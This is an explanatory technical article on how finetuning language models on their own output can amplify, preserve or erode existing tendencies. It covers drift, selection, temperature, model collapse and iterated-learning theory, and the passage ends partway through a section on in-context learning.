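# Self-bias amplification in language-model finetuning: how training on a model's own output can strengthen its existing preferences

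## What self-bias is and how a model's own output enters its training

In self-bias amplification, a tendency that a language model already has grows stronger through finetuning on text that the model or one of its predecessors wrote, selected or judged. Finetuning means further training a model that has already learned from a large general corpus. Much of the text used for finetuning now comes from models, partly because it is cheap to produce and partly because training on it works. *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From* (2026) found that in short finetuning runs at a low learning rate, a model gained more from its own output than from that of other models, including stronger ones. But the text reflects a model's habits as well as its skills, and how finetuning changes those habits depends on how the developer samples, filters and scores the text.

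### The model and how developers train it

Given a prompt *x*, a language model assigns a probability π(*y* | *x*) to every possible response *y*. At each point in a response, it gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose a model gets a question that two sentences would answer, and it writes a long answer 60% of the time and a short one 40% of the time. Each figure is a total over a vast number of different texts, any one of which is very improbable. Because products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, researchers work with log-probabilities, which turn those products into sums. The natural logarithm of 0.6 is about −0.51 and that of 0.4 is about −0.92. The gap of 0.41 measures how strongly the model favours long answers, and a gap of zero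 would mean that it favours neither length.

Sampling means drawing a response at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature first sharpens or flattens them by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they again sum to one. If the choice between a long and a short answer depended on a single token, a temperature of 1 would leave the share of long answers at 60%, a temperature of 0.5 would raise it to 69%, and a temperature near zero would make every answer long. A low temperature can therefore turn a model's modest preference into a total one in its output before any training. *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) points out that low temperatures also reduce variety.

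Supervised finetuning (SFT) adjusts a model's parameters to raise the log-probability of a given response to a prompt. The training loss is lowest when the model produces each kind of response in the same proportion as the dataset. If our model already gives long answers 60% of the time, a dataset with 60% long answers therefore keeps it there, while one with 80% pulls it towards 80%. Because the same parameters produce every response, a training step that raises the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of others. Learning dynamics is the study of these side effects, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) builds a general method on it.

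Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs, each with a chosen response *y*⁺ and a rejected response *y*⁻. It minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right]\right)$$

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the model as it stood before this training. The first term in the square brackets is the log-probability that the chosen response has gained since the start, and the second is the same for the rejected one. If the chosen answer is long and the rejected one short, training widens the gap in favour of length. The constant β governs how strongly the loss penalizes departures from the reference.

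In reinforcement learning (RL), the model generates its own responses instead of being given them. A reward function scores the responses, and training raises the probability of those that scored well. Responses sampled from the current version of the model being trained are called *on-policy* data. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1, describes a common version of RL. For each question, the team sampled 16 responses and gave each an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 10 of our model's 16 answers are long, and a poorly designed reward gives 1 to long answers and 0 to short ones, each long answer gets an advantage of about +0.77 and each short one about −1.29, so the update favours length. If the reward depended only on correctness, and long and short answers were correct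 equally often, the effects on length would cancel on average.

### Bias in writing and bias in judging

A self-bias is a tendency that a model already has, in what it writes or rates highly, and that the task does not call for. Our model's 60% is a bias only because a short answer would do. If the request were for a full proof, the task would call for that length.

Developers also use models as judges, to score or compare responses. Self-preference is the form of self-bias specific to this role, in which a model rates its own text above equally good text by others. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji, 2026) reports this pattern from earlier measurements. A model can have a bias in its writing without self-preference, or self-preference without a bias in its writing. Our long-winded model might, as a judge, choose equally good long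 and short answers equally often, regardless of who wrote them. Another model might write answers of the right length for each question and still score them above equally good ones from a competitor.

A judge's preference for longer responses, regardless of who wrote them, counts as self-bias but not as self-preference. *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou et al., 2026) tested nine judges on 50 comparisons in which length could mislead them. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better response in only 30% of the comparisons, worse than chance, but in 68% when given a written rubric. The test is small, though the gap is too wide to be noise. If such a judge also writes long answers, it will tend to favour its own work even if authorship doesn't affect its judgment, so a fair measurement of self-preference has to hold length constant.

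### Amplification, persistence, drift and collapse

A *generation* is one round of producing data with a model and training the next model on it. Amplification means that the measured strength of a tendency rises from one generation to the next by more than noise. For example, if the share of long answers runs 60, 66, 73, 80% over successive generations, the tendency is being amplified, whereas if it runs 60, 61, 59, 60%, the tendency only persists.

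How much of a change is noise depends on the measurement. An estimate of a 60% share from 100 responses has a standard error of about 5 points, so a reading of 65% could easily be noise. With 2,400 responses, the standard error falls to 1 point. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) takes noise into account in its threshold for amplification. GPT-4o-mini rated the strength of a trait from 1 to 100, and a run counted as amplification if the score in the fourth or a later cycle was at least 15 points above that of the first model with the trait. Slow growth may not reach this threshold. A single early jump that then held steady would reach it, although comparing each round with the previous one would show one round of amplification followed by persistence.

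Drift is change with no preferred direction, caused by training on a finite random sample. Suppose a model gives long answers 60% of the time, and the next model is finetuned on 100 of its answers. The sample might contain 55 long answers or 66, and SFT pulls the next model towards that proportion. Across many parallel runs, the average stays at 60% while individual runs scatter around it. A single run that rises from 60% to 70% could therefore be drift or amplification, and only repeated runs can separate the two, even if the researcher measures both endpoints perfectly.

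Model collapse is the loss of rare content and variety under repeated training on generated data. It is distinct from amplification, though people often confuse the two, and either can occur without the other. Our model could move to 90% long answers while its answers stayed correct, fluent and varied. Roe and colleagues saw something close to this in DPO runs with a trait of superstitious optimism. The trait grew, coherence mostly stayed high, and the spread of the model's probabilities over possible continuations at first widened, although both coherence and spread fell under more extreme settings. Conversely, the model could keep giving 60% long answers while those answers all settled into one outline and the occasional reply that used a worked example disappeared, so counting long answers would not reveal the loss of variety.

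### How output gets back into training

A model's output enters its training most directly when the model writes its own instruction data. A developer supplies some example tasks, has the model invent and answer more, and finetunes it on the result, so the model's tendencies shape the questions as well as the answers. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 queries each and measured the range of meanings with the Vendi score, which gives an effective number of distinct kinds. Without example tasks, DeepSeek-V4 scored 12.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 11.1, and the meanings covered differed visibly between models. The benchmark pool of 175 example tasks scored 20.0, and using a whole dataset as the starting material raised the score to 29.1. The developer's choice of starting material therefore has a large effect on whose preferences end up in the data.

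Developers rarely train on everything a model writes. They draw several responses to each prompt and keep the ones that pass a check, a procedure called rejection sampling. This is one kind of *selection*, which is any step that makes some of a model's outputs more likely than others to enter or dominate the training data. The check may come from an outside source, such as an answer key or software tests, or from the model itself. In *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026), one model generates solutions to unlabelled questions, verifies them and learns from them, without an outside teacher. Ren and colleagues name eleven methods that reuse model-made examples or evaluations.

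Samples from reinforcement learning are also used for SFT, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1. After R1's first RL stage, DeepSeek sampled several responses per prompt, kept the correct ones, and removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or code blocks. This left about 600,000 samples, selected for style as well as correctness. Roughly 200,000 more came from elsewhere, including the SFT data of an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a still earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, wrote the non-reasoning responses in that dataset, and human annotators checked them. V2.5's phrasing could therefore have reached R1 through V3's SFT data.

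More than one model has been trained this way. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models as following the R1 recipe, and OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a verbal tic partly to the reuse of RL samples in SFT. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaced one RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which the model still trains on its own responses but learns to match probabilities supplied by teacher models.

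The next model's starting point also varies. In *reset* training, each generation starts from the model as it was before any finetuning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes that the SFT stage on the 800,000 samples started this way, from DeepSeek-V3-Base rather than from the checkpoint that had produced the reasoning data. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), on a model for agents in the physical world, reports that its developers also used a reset, filtering the RL model's output and then retraining from the clean pretraining checkpoint. In *continual* training, each generation starts from the last trained model instead. A tendency acquired in finetuning can reach the next model only through the data after a reset, whereas continual training also preserves it in the parameters.

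Models also influence training as judges. DeepSeek-V3 compared pairs of candidate responses to produce data for the reward model that scored R1's helpfulness. The team had it judge each pair four times with the order of the responses randomized, averaged the verdicts, and kept only the 66,000 pairs with a clear difference. They also kept the lengths of chosen and rejected responses comparable across the dataset. Matching lengths would largely prevent our model's long-windedness from entering training through the judge, but neither that nor randomizing the order would remove a judge's preference for its own phrasing.

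The widest and least controlled route is the public web, from which developers draw most pretraining text. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages held AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, after correcting for detector errors. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. It was 27.5% on the least connected sites and 11.6% on the most central ones, so a developer's exposure depends on which pages it keeps after filtering. The DeepSeek team did not deliberately add synthetic text to V3-Base's pretraining data, but they found that the data included web pages with a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models. Because web text mixes the habits of many models with those of people, training on it feeds a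 model's own habits back much less directly than training on the model's own samples.

Outsiders cannot tell how much of their own output most commercial models are trained on. The AI Accountability Lab evaluates developers' public summaries of training data, and in its evaluation titled *Claude Opus 5* it found that Anthropic's summaries describe the data mostly at a high level.

Reusing a model's output in training does not necessarily mean that any bias grows. Marin-Llobet and colleagues argue that bias does grow, because biased output sways human decisions, the decisions flow back into text and feedback, and each new model becomes more distorted. They cite studies in which later models showed stronger biases, but they did not measure the loop itself. Roe and colleagues ran such loops and mostly saw traits hold steady or fade, with reliable growth only under continual DPO. Each round of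 training involves sampling responses, judging them, selecting some and updating the model. Any of these steps might leave the long answers at 60%, so explaining a rise means identifying which step causes it.

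## Why unselected samples cause drift and selected samples cause amplification

In the simplest loop, a developer samples responses from a model at temperature 1, keeps all of them, and finetunes the same model on them. On average, the first update does not change the model, although *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) warns that directly imitating a model's own samples may reinforce its errors and stylistic quirks. *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) describes something close to this loop: a model writes as few as one solution per programming problem, then trains on the solutions without anyone running or checking them.

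### Why the average update is zero

For each sampled response, SFT moves the parameters along the gradient ∇ log π(*y* | *x*), which is the direction that raises the response's log-probability fastest. The average of this gradient over everything the model might have sampled is

$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)=\sum_y\nabla\pi(y|x)=\nabla\sum_y\pi(y|x)=\nabla 1=0$$

The first sum weights each response's log-probability gradient by the chance that the model samples that response. Since ∇ log π = ∇π / π, multiplying by the weight π leaves ∇π. Summing ∇π over all possible responses gives the gradient of their total probability. That total is 1 whatever the parameters are, so its gradient is zero.

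Suppose the model writes long answers 60% of the time, and training can adjust only the log-odds of a long answer, which start at log(60/40). Each long sample raises the log-odds by 0.4 times the learning rate, and each short sample lowers them by 0.6 times the learning rate. Long samples are more common but have a smaller effect, so the changes cancel on average: 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0. Training on unselected samples therefore doesn't strengthen the preference for long answers on average, even though most of the samples are long.

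The result covers every parameter, so to a first approximation the expected change is also zero for behaviour that the samples don't display. But it holds only for the first step, because the remaining samples were drawn from the model as it was before that step. Drawing fresh samples before every step restores the zero average. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proves that the parameters then form a martingale, a random process whose expected next value is its present value. If the steps are small, the response probabilities are also very nearly a martingale.

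### What a finite sample does

The tendency can drift even when its average change is zero. Among 100 samples from our model, the number of long answers has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. If the next model reproduces its data exactly, one generation typically moves the tendency by about 4.9 percentage points in either direction. The next generation starts from the new value, and its average change is again zero, so it doesn't tend to return to 60%.

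*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) analyses this process for a choice between two outcomes. It shows that every run eventually draws a sample containing only one outcome and can never produce the other again, and that an outcome's chance of disappearing is one minus its starting share. In our example, where the outcomes are long and short answers, the standard deviation across parallel runs grows to about 11 points after five generations and 21 after twenty, but the average stays at 60%. Since every run ends at either 100% or 0%, each must have a 0.6 probability of ending at 100% and a 0.4 probability of ending at 0%.

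With 100 samples per generation, the tendency would take about 135 generations on average to reach 0% or 100%, according to a standard approximation from population genetics, which uses the same mathematics to describe gene variants. This time grows in proportion to the sample size. With 10,000 samples, the tendency typically moves only half a percentage point per generation, so drift hardly matters over a handful of generations for a tendency this common.

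Rare content is much more vulnerable to drift. Suresh and colleagues show that an item that occurs λ times in the original data survives *k* generations with probability at least 1 − exp(−λ/*k*). If the original 100 answers include 40 short ones, short answers have at least a 98% chance of surviving ten generations. For a phrase that occurs only once, the chance is about 16%. Drift can therefore remove most of a model's unusual phrasings long before it noticeably changes the balance between long and short answers.

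Drift moves any one preference up or down with no average direction, but it reduces variety on average. Huang and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which is highest when probability is spread evenly, and prove that expected entropy falls if the curvature of the entropy function meets a certain condition. With two outcomes, for example, entropy is 0.673 when one has a probability of 60%. If that probability is equally likely to rise or fall by ten points, entropy becomes either 0.611 at 70% or 0.693 at 50%, an average of 0.652. Huang and colleagues also reversed the training, lowering the probability of every sampled response. Their theory predicts that entropy still falls on average, through rare but large drops, even though lowering common responses most often would seem to increase variety. They observed such drops in the experiment.

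*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that the outcome of a single run matters more than the average, because a developer trains only one sequence of models and can't average over many. That is the right way to assess the developer's risk, but finding out why a tendency grew requires comparing runs. When Roe and colleagues repeated the few SFT runs in which a trait had grown, changing only the random seed, the growth usually disappeared, as would be expected if much of it was drift.

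### How selection gives the change a direction

The cancellation depends on every sampled response having equal weight. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* gives a more general objective, in which each response's log-probability is multiplied by a score. A filter is the special case where the score is 1 for responses the developer keeps and 0 for the rest. In our example, the average push on the log-odds becomes 0.24 times the average score of long answers minus the average score of short ones, with the subtraction done first. If the two averages are equal, the push is zero. Otherwise, it has the same sign in every round.

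Two examples show how quickly small differences compound. Both assume that samples are large enough for drift to be negligible and that each generation fits its data exactly, unlike a Bayesian learner, which would combine the data with prior expectations. In the first, the developer keeps every response, but the choice between the two types of response is sampled at a temperature of 0.8. This raises the odds to the power 1/0.8 = 1.25, so odds of 1.5 become 1.66, and the more common type's share rises from 60% to 62.4%. In the second, the developer samples at temperature 1, and a filter keeps long answers 1.2 times as often as short ones, which multiplies the odds of a long answer by 1.2 each round.

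| Generation | All samples kept, temperature 1 (average) | All samples kept, temperature 0.8 | Filter keeps long answers 1.2 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 62.4% | 64.3% |
| 2 | 60% | 65.3% | 68.4% |
| 3 | 60% | 68.8% | 72.2% |
| 5 | 60% | 77.5% | 78.9% |
| 10 | 60% | 97.8% | 90.3% |

The two mechanisms give similar figures after five generations, but low-temperature sampling amplifies whatever preference the model already has, while a filter does so only if the filter favours the same responses. A low temperature multiplies the log-odds, so its effect grows as the preference gets stronger. A model that wrote 50% long answers would stay at 50%, and one that wrote 10% would drop to 6% in a single round. The filter adds a constant amount to the log-odds, which pushes the model towards long answers from any starting point. The model that began at 10% would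 reach about 41% after ten rounds.

A filter can select for long answers without measuring length. If long answers are correct 72% of the time and short ones 60%, filtering for correctness keeps long answers 1.2 times as often as short ones. But Huang and colleagues show that under a pass-or-fail reward, an ideal update multiplies the probability of every passing response by the same factor, so the proportions among correct answers stay the same. A correctness filter would therefore amplify the habits that go with being correct and leave the rest to drift.

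Selection is easier to distinguish from drift when the sample is larger. Five generations at temperature 0.8 add 17.5 points to the tendency, but with 100 samples per generation, drift alone would produce a rise at least that large in roughly one run in twenty. With 10,000 samples, drift over five generations has a standard deviation of about 1 point, so the same rise would clearly not be due to drift alone.

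Developers can also select without meaning to. In *SPECTRUM*, Long, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small coding model for five rounds on all of its own completions, including failed and empty ones. Their training loss averages over the tokens in each record. But the zero-average result requires the sum of the token log-probabilities, and dividing that sum by the response's length weights each response by one over its length. Each token in a 400-token record therefore counts a quarter as much as one in a 100-token record. The expected first update then favours short responses, as if the developer had rewarded brevity.

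Decoding settings also matter. With standard sampling, the share of single attempts that were correct rose from 37.9% to 41.5% in Long and colleagues' experiment, while the number of structurally different correct programs in 64 attempts fell from 12.8 to 8.5 per task. Drift could explain the loss of variety, but not easily the rise in accuracy. Sharpening the model's probabilities, through temperature, truncation or weighting, would tend to produce both if the model's most probable programs were correct more often than its others. In a comparison run, the team generated the training data at a temperature of 1.5, with unlikely tokens removed. Accuracy fell by about 1.9 points over the five rounds, and more of the variety remained. Neither run filtered for correctness, so the difference suggests that decoding changed the outcome, but a single training run per setting can't prove it.

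### What the research on model collapse adds

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), the best-known account of such loops, traces their loss of variety to three kinds of error. The main one comes from finite samples and would vanish with infinite data. The others come from models that cannot represent the data exactly and from training procedures that don't find the best fit. The paper proves that when finite sampling is the only source of error, a distribution over any number of discrete outcomes ends up concentrated on one of them, and each outcome's chance of being that one is its original probability. This extends the 60–40 result to more than two outcomes. It implies collapse, but not that the most common outcome gains probability on average.

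Their language-model experiment tests a different mixture of causes. They finetuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then repeatedly on its own continuations. They generated the continuations with five-way beam search, a strong form of selection that tracks the five most probable partial continuations at each step and so approximates the single most probable text. As expected from such selection, later generations produced more text that the first model considered likely, but they also produced some text that the first model would never have written. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers led to a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The experiment shows that a loop can degrade a language model, but not how much of the damage random sampling would have caused.

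Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, dispute how far the result extends. They found eight definitions of model collapse in the literature and argue that the *Nature* team's results fall under several of them. In the language-model experiment, the error on real text rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5–50% above that of the first model, so by some definitions no collapse occurred. They also re-examine the theory for bell curves, in which each generation estimates a mean and a spread from samples of the previous one. The spread shrinks to zero, but the growing distance from the original curve comes from the mean, which wanders at random. Even in this theory, then, a model's preferences (the mean) can change separately from its variety (the spread).

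The other dispute is about whether new data replaces old data. Shumailov and colleagues' theory assumes that each generation discards all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) confirmed that replacing data this way tends to lead to collapse, but found that adding generated data to the original data avoids it. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, consider it most realistic that developers accumulate old and new data and train on a subset. These criticisms apply most to pretraining on web text. The drift model better fits a finetuning loop that generates a new dataset each round and trains only on that, because such a loop does replace its data.

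### When outputs match the training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, had already asked when such a loop amplifies a bias. Their example is a set of photographs of female healthcare workers, two-thirds labelled as nurses and one-third as doctors, with nothing in the pictures to distinguish the two. A classifier that always picks the more probable label labels everyone a nurse, which makes the next dataset more lopsided. A classifier that picks labels at random in the proportions it has learned labels two-thirds of them nurses and preserves the ratio. The two classifiers have learned the same probabilities and differ only in how they use them to choose a label, just as sampling at a temperature near zero differs from sampling at temperature 1.

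They call a training procedure *consistently calibrated* if the bias in a model's outputs is, on average, within some error δ of the bias in its training data. Suppose that each round adds *m* human-labelled examples and *k* model-labelled ones. They prove that the model's bias can then never move further from that of the human data than

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

Each new model may add an error of up to δ to the bias in its data, while the human examples dilute the bias that earlier models added. The two effects balance at this limit. If models label 80% of the new examples, a calibration error of 1 point can grow to at most 5 points, however long the loop runs. Without human data, the formula gives no limit.

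The size of δ visibly affected the results of the experiments. In one, an image model labelled the people in photographs of activities. For activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female, the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the added images, it did so 97% of the time. For activities with mostly male labels, predictions moved towards "male". Most of the shift from about 70% to 97% was already present in the first model's predictions, before any feedback.

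Taori and Hashimoto also finetuned the small language model GPT-2 for 13 rounds, starting each time from the pretrained model. The model again wrote 80% of the added data. They compared beam search with nucleus sampling, which samples only from the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability. They counted quotation marks as a rough measure of repetitive text. The average rose from 2.5 to 5.7 per text under beam search, exceeding the theoretical limit they calculated with δ estimated from the first model. It rose from 0.4 to 0.6 under nucleus sampling. The share of toxic texts stayed at 14.5% under nucleus sampling and fell to 11.5% under beam search, so selection can also weaken a tendency. Nucleus sampling still removes the least probable tokens, which might explain its slight increase in quotation marks.

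### Where the simple account breaks

Most finetuning takes many steps on one fixed sample, often over several passes, called *epochs*. For the choice between long and short answers, extra epochs only bring the model closer to the proportions in its sample, as the drift model already assumes. But a real sample consists of particular texts, and a model that fits 100 texts exactly can produce only those 100, so variety may disappear much faster than one would expect from the balance between long and short answers. Memorization can even stabilize a measured tendency. When Taori and Hashimoto trained GPT-2 for five times as many epochs and kept using beam search, the final number of quotation marks was 0.8 instead of 5.7, because the memorized outputs resembled random draws from the training data. But the model also became much worse at predicting new text, as measured by its perplexity, which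 rose from 32 to 599.

The account also assumes that the model can represent its training data. Suppose a model writes long answers to 90% of requests for proofs and 30% of simple questions, and its successor can't distinguish the two kinds of prompt. If there are equal numbers of each, the successor writes long answers to 60% of both. The overall share of long answers stays the same, but the share for simple questions doubles. This happens without any selection, and in the same direction in every run. A model that continues training from its own parameters starts out able to represent what it has just written. After a reset, the new model has to learn the behaviour again from limited data, and Roe and colleagues suggest that traits often fade in such runs because the new model imitates the old one imperfectly.

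Finally, the training prompts may differ from the prompts people give the model, or may change between rounds. Suppose our model writes long answers to 80% of requests for explanations and 40% of factual questions. If explanations grow from half of the training prompts to three-quarters, the share of long answers in the data rises from 60% to 70%, even though every response is an unselected sample. A model that distinguished the two kinds of prompt perfectly would still answer each kind as before, but one that distinguished them imperfectly would give long answers to factual questions more often.

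Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*, tested a shifting mix of this kind. They finetuned Llama 3.1 8B to continue news articles and raised the proportion of right-leaning articles in each round, to imitate users who stay with a model that serves them well. Over three rounds, the share of right-leaning continuations on a balanced test set rose from 55.9% to 59.8% when people had written the training continuations, and to 71.4% when the previous model had written them. The mix of prompts changed in the same way in both cases, so it can't explain the larger rise alone. Some of the gap may come from the measurement, which used only one deterministic continuation per article. As with a temperature near zero, a small change in the underlying probabilities can switch many continuations from one side to the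 other.

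## Repeated training as a chain of learners: the iterated-learning account

The drift model assumes each new model learns only from its sample. But a finetuned model also carries expectations from pretraining, which make some habits easier for it to pick up than others. Researchers who study how languages evolve include such expectations in their theory of *iterated learning*, in which each learner infers a rule from examples its predecessor produced, then produces examples for the next learner. They developed the theory to find out whether human languages share so many properties because of innate constraints, or because easily learned languages survive repeated transmission. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, worked out where such a chain ends up if every learner reasons by Bayes' rule.

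### What each learner brings to the chain

Bayes' rule gives the probability that a learner should assign to a rule *h* after seeing examples *d*:

$$P(h|d)=\frac{P(d|h)\,P(h)}{P(d)}$$

The *prior* P(*h*) is the rule's probability before the learner sees any examples. The *likelihood* P(*d* | *h*) is the probability that someone following the rule would produce those examples. The *posterior* is the rule's probability after the learner sees them. It equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by P(*d*) so that the posteriors of all rules add up to one. Griffiths and Kalish treat the prior as a measure of how much evidence a learner needs before it adopts a rule, whatever the reason, and advise against reading it as a conscious belief or an innate constraint. A pretrained network also has a prior in their sense.

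The posterior doesn't settle which rule the learner adopts. A *sampler* draws a rule at random in proportion to the posterior, while a *maximizer* always takes the most probable one. Griffiths and Kalish prove that a chain of samplers converges to the prior. Suppose that the predecessor's rule *h*′ already follows the prior. The probability that the next learner adopts *h* is then

$$\sum_d P(h|d)\sum_{h'}P(d|h')P(h')=\sum_d P(h|d)P(d)=P(h)\sum_d P(d|h)=P(h)$$

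Once the distribution of rules in the chain matches the prior, it stays that way. The chain also converges to the prior from any starting point, provided that learners can eventually move from any rule to any other. The initial examples directly influence only the first learner, whereas the prior influences every learner. Passing on more examples slows convergence because each learner copies its predecessor more faithfully, but the chain still converges to the prior.

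When the learners are maximizers, by contrast, transmission can magnify weak biases into strong universals, which are properties that nearly every language shares, as Kirby, Dowman and Griffiths (2007) show in *Innateness and culture in the evolution of language*. Experiments with people give some support to both results. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007), in *Iterated Learning*, had people learn mathematical functions from one another and found that the chains converged on the learners' biases, as predicted. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which chains of adults gradually eliminated unpredictable variation from an artificial language, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

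### An example with two rules

Suppose a learner considers only two rules. Under the verbose rule, 90% of answers are long, and under the concise rule, 90% are short. The prior probability is 0.6 for the verbose rule and 0.4 for the concise one, and each learner sees one answer from its predecessor. If that answer is short, the prior times the likelihood is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the verbose rule and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for the concise rule, so the posterior probability of the verbose rule is 0.06/0.42, or 14%. After a long answer, it is 93%.

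A sampler with a verbose predecessor becomes verbose with a probability of 0.9 × 0.93 + 0.1 × 0.14, or about 85%. With a concise predecessor, the probability is 22%. If 60% of learners in one generation are verbose, the share in the next is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.22, which is again 60%. A chain that starts with a concise learner has a 54% chance of being verbose after five generations, and that chance approaches 60% as the chain continues.

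A maximizer in the same position adopts the verbose rule after a long answer and the concise rule after a short one. It therefore picks the wrong rule 10% of the time, whichever rule its predecessor followed, so the chain settles at 50/50 and the prior has no effect.

Now suppose that each answer matches its rule only 55% of the time. After a short answer, the verbose rule scores 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 and the concise rule scores 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22. Maximizers therefore adopt the verbose rule in every generation, whether the answer is short or long. Samplers still adopt it 60% of the time in the long run.

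| What each learner sees | Samplers following the verbose rule | Maximizers following the verbose rule |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, 55% reliable | 60% | 100% |
| One answer, 90% reliable | 60% | 50% |
| Two answers, each 90% reliable | 60% | 95% |
| One answer, 90% reliable, but on half the prompts both rules give the same answer | 60% | 92% |

The last two rows show why maximizers often exaggerate a prior. If one of two answers is long and the other short, they cancel out, and the learner's choice depends only on its prior. The same happens when the only prompt requests a full proof, which both rules would answer at length. In such cases, a sampler picks the verbose rule 60% of the time and a maximizer picks it every time. The strength of the prior hardly affects the maximizer's result. In the last row, any prior for the verbose rule between 50% and 90% leads to the same 92%, which is far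 above a prior of 51% but only slightly above one of 89%.

Learners can be almost certain to adopt one rule without much effect on their behaviour. In the first row, every maximizer adopts the verbose rule, but that rule produces only 55% long answers, compared with 51% if the rules followed the prior.

A measured tendency can also grow without the prior being exaggerated. If the first samplers are concise, verbosity rises over the generations to the prior's level of 60%, which counts as amplification by the usual measure. Verbosity falls to the same level if the first samplers are all verbose. Telling a return to the prior from an exaggeration of it therefore requires measuring the prior independently.

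All these results assume that learners know how their examples were produced. That assumption fails if a filter removes some answers and the learner treats the rest as an ordinary sample. With a filter that keeps long answers 1.2 times as often as short ones, samplers in the 90% example settle at 63% verbose instead of 60%. When each model fits its data exactly, the same filter raises a 60% tendency to 90% in ten rounds. A prior that is applied again in every generation can therefore keep a weak filter's effect from compounding.

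### Ren and colleagues' three phases

Ren and colleagues apply this theory to language models and divide each generation into three phases. In the *imitation* phase, a new agent starts from the prior and updates it on its predecessor's examples. In the *interaction* phase, it uses what it has learned in a task, and the results eliminate unsuitable rules. This phase includes filtering responses, ranking them and revising them after feedback. In the *transmission* phase, the agent takes the most probable of the remaining rules and generates examples for its successor.

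According to their Proposition 1, the agents' posterior concentrates on a single rule after many generations. This rule is a "stationary point" of the prior, such as a local maximum, among the rules that pass the interaction phase. They conclude that bias in the prior is "guaranteed to be amplified generation-by-generation". The proposition assumes that all agents share the same prior, update it by Bayes' rule, see enough examples and pick the most probable rule, and that the interaction phase removes every unsuitable rule.

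The proof likens the chain to expectation-maximization (EM), a statistical algorithm that alternates between filling in unobserved data and re-estimating a model. When each agent passes on *m* examples and *m* is large, its successor chooses approximately

$$h_t=\arg\max_h\left\{\mathbb{E}_{d\sim P(d|h_{t-1})}\big[\log P(d|h)\big]+\frac{1}{m}\log P_0(h)\right\}$$

where *P*₀ is the shared prior. The first term is the average log-probability that a candidate rule assigns to the predecessor's examples, and it is highest for the predecessor's own rule. The second term is the prior's influence, which shrinks as *m* grows. In the 90% example, the concise rule beats the verbose one by 1.76 on the first term when the predecessor is concise. The prior favours the verbose rule by only 0.41/*m*. A concise chain would therefore stay concise for ever.

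The formula replaces random examples with their average. With random samples, any odd number of 90%-reliable answers leads maximizers to the same 50/50 split, because a majority of one outweighs the prior. If each learner sees 11 answers, a chain changes its rule only about once in 3,400 generations, so in practice it keeps the rule it started with. The guarantee therefore fails for clearly distinct rules, even when the learners meet its assumptions. Griffiths and Kalish had noted that EM can settle on a suboptimal rule when the possible rules are discrete. Ren and colleagues point out that passing on too many examples makes the chain evolve slowly.

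The assumption of a shared prior seems less critical. Ren and colleagues ran chains that mixed different models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3, and saw the same trends. They require only that the models' biases point in the same direction. If the biases point in different directions, the result may depend on the most biased model. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away*, on language change in human communities, cites work in which the strongest bias in a mixed chain prevailed, though indirectly.

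### Whether a language model picks the most probable rule

To connect the theory with language models, Ren and colleagues start from in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed. They build on earlier work that treats this as implicit Bayesian inference. The prompt's instructions and the model's pretraining supply the prior, the examples supply the evidence, and the model continues the pattern that it has inferred. Its probability for a new example is

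$$P(d_{\text{new}}|d)=\sum_h P(d_{\text{new}}|h)\,P(h|d)$$

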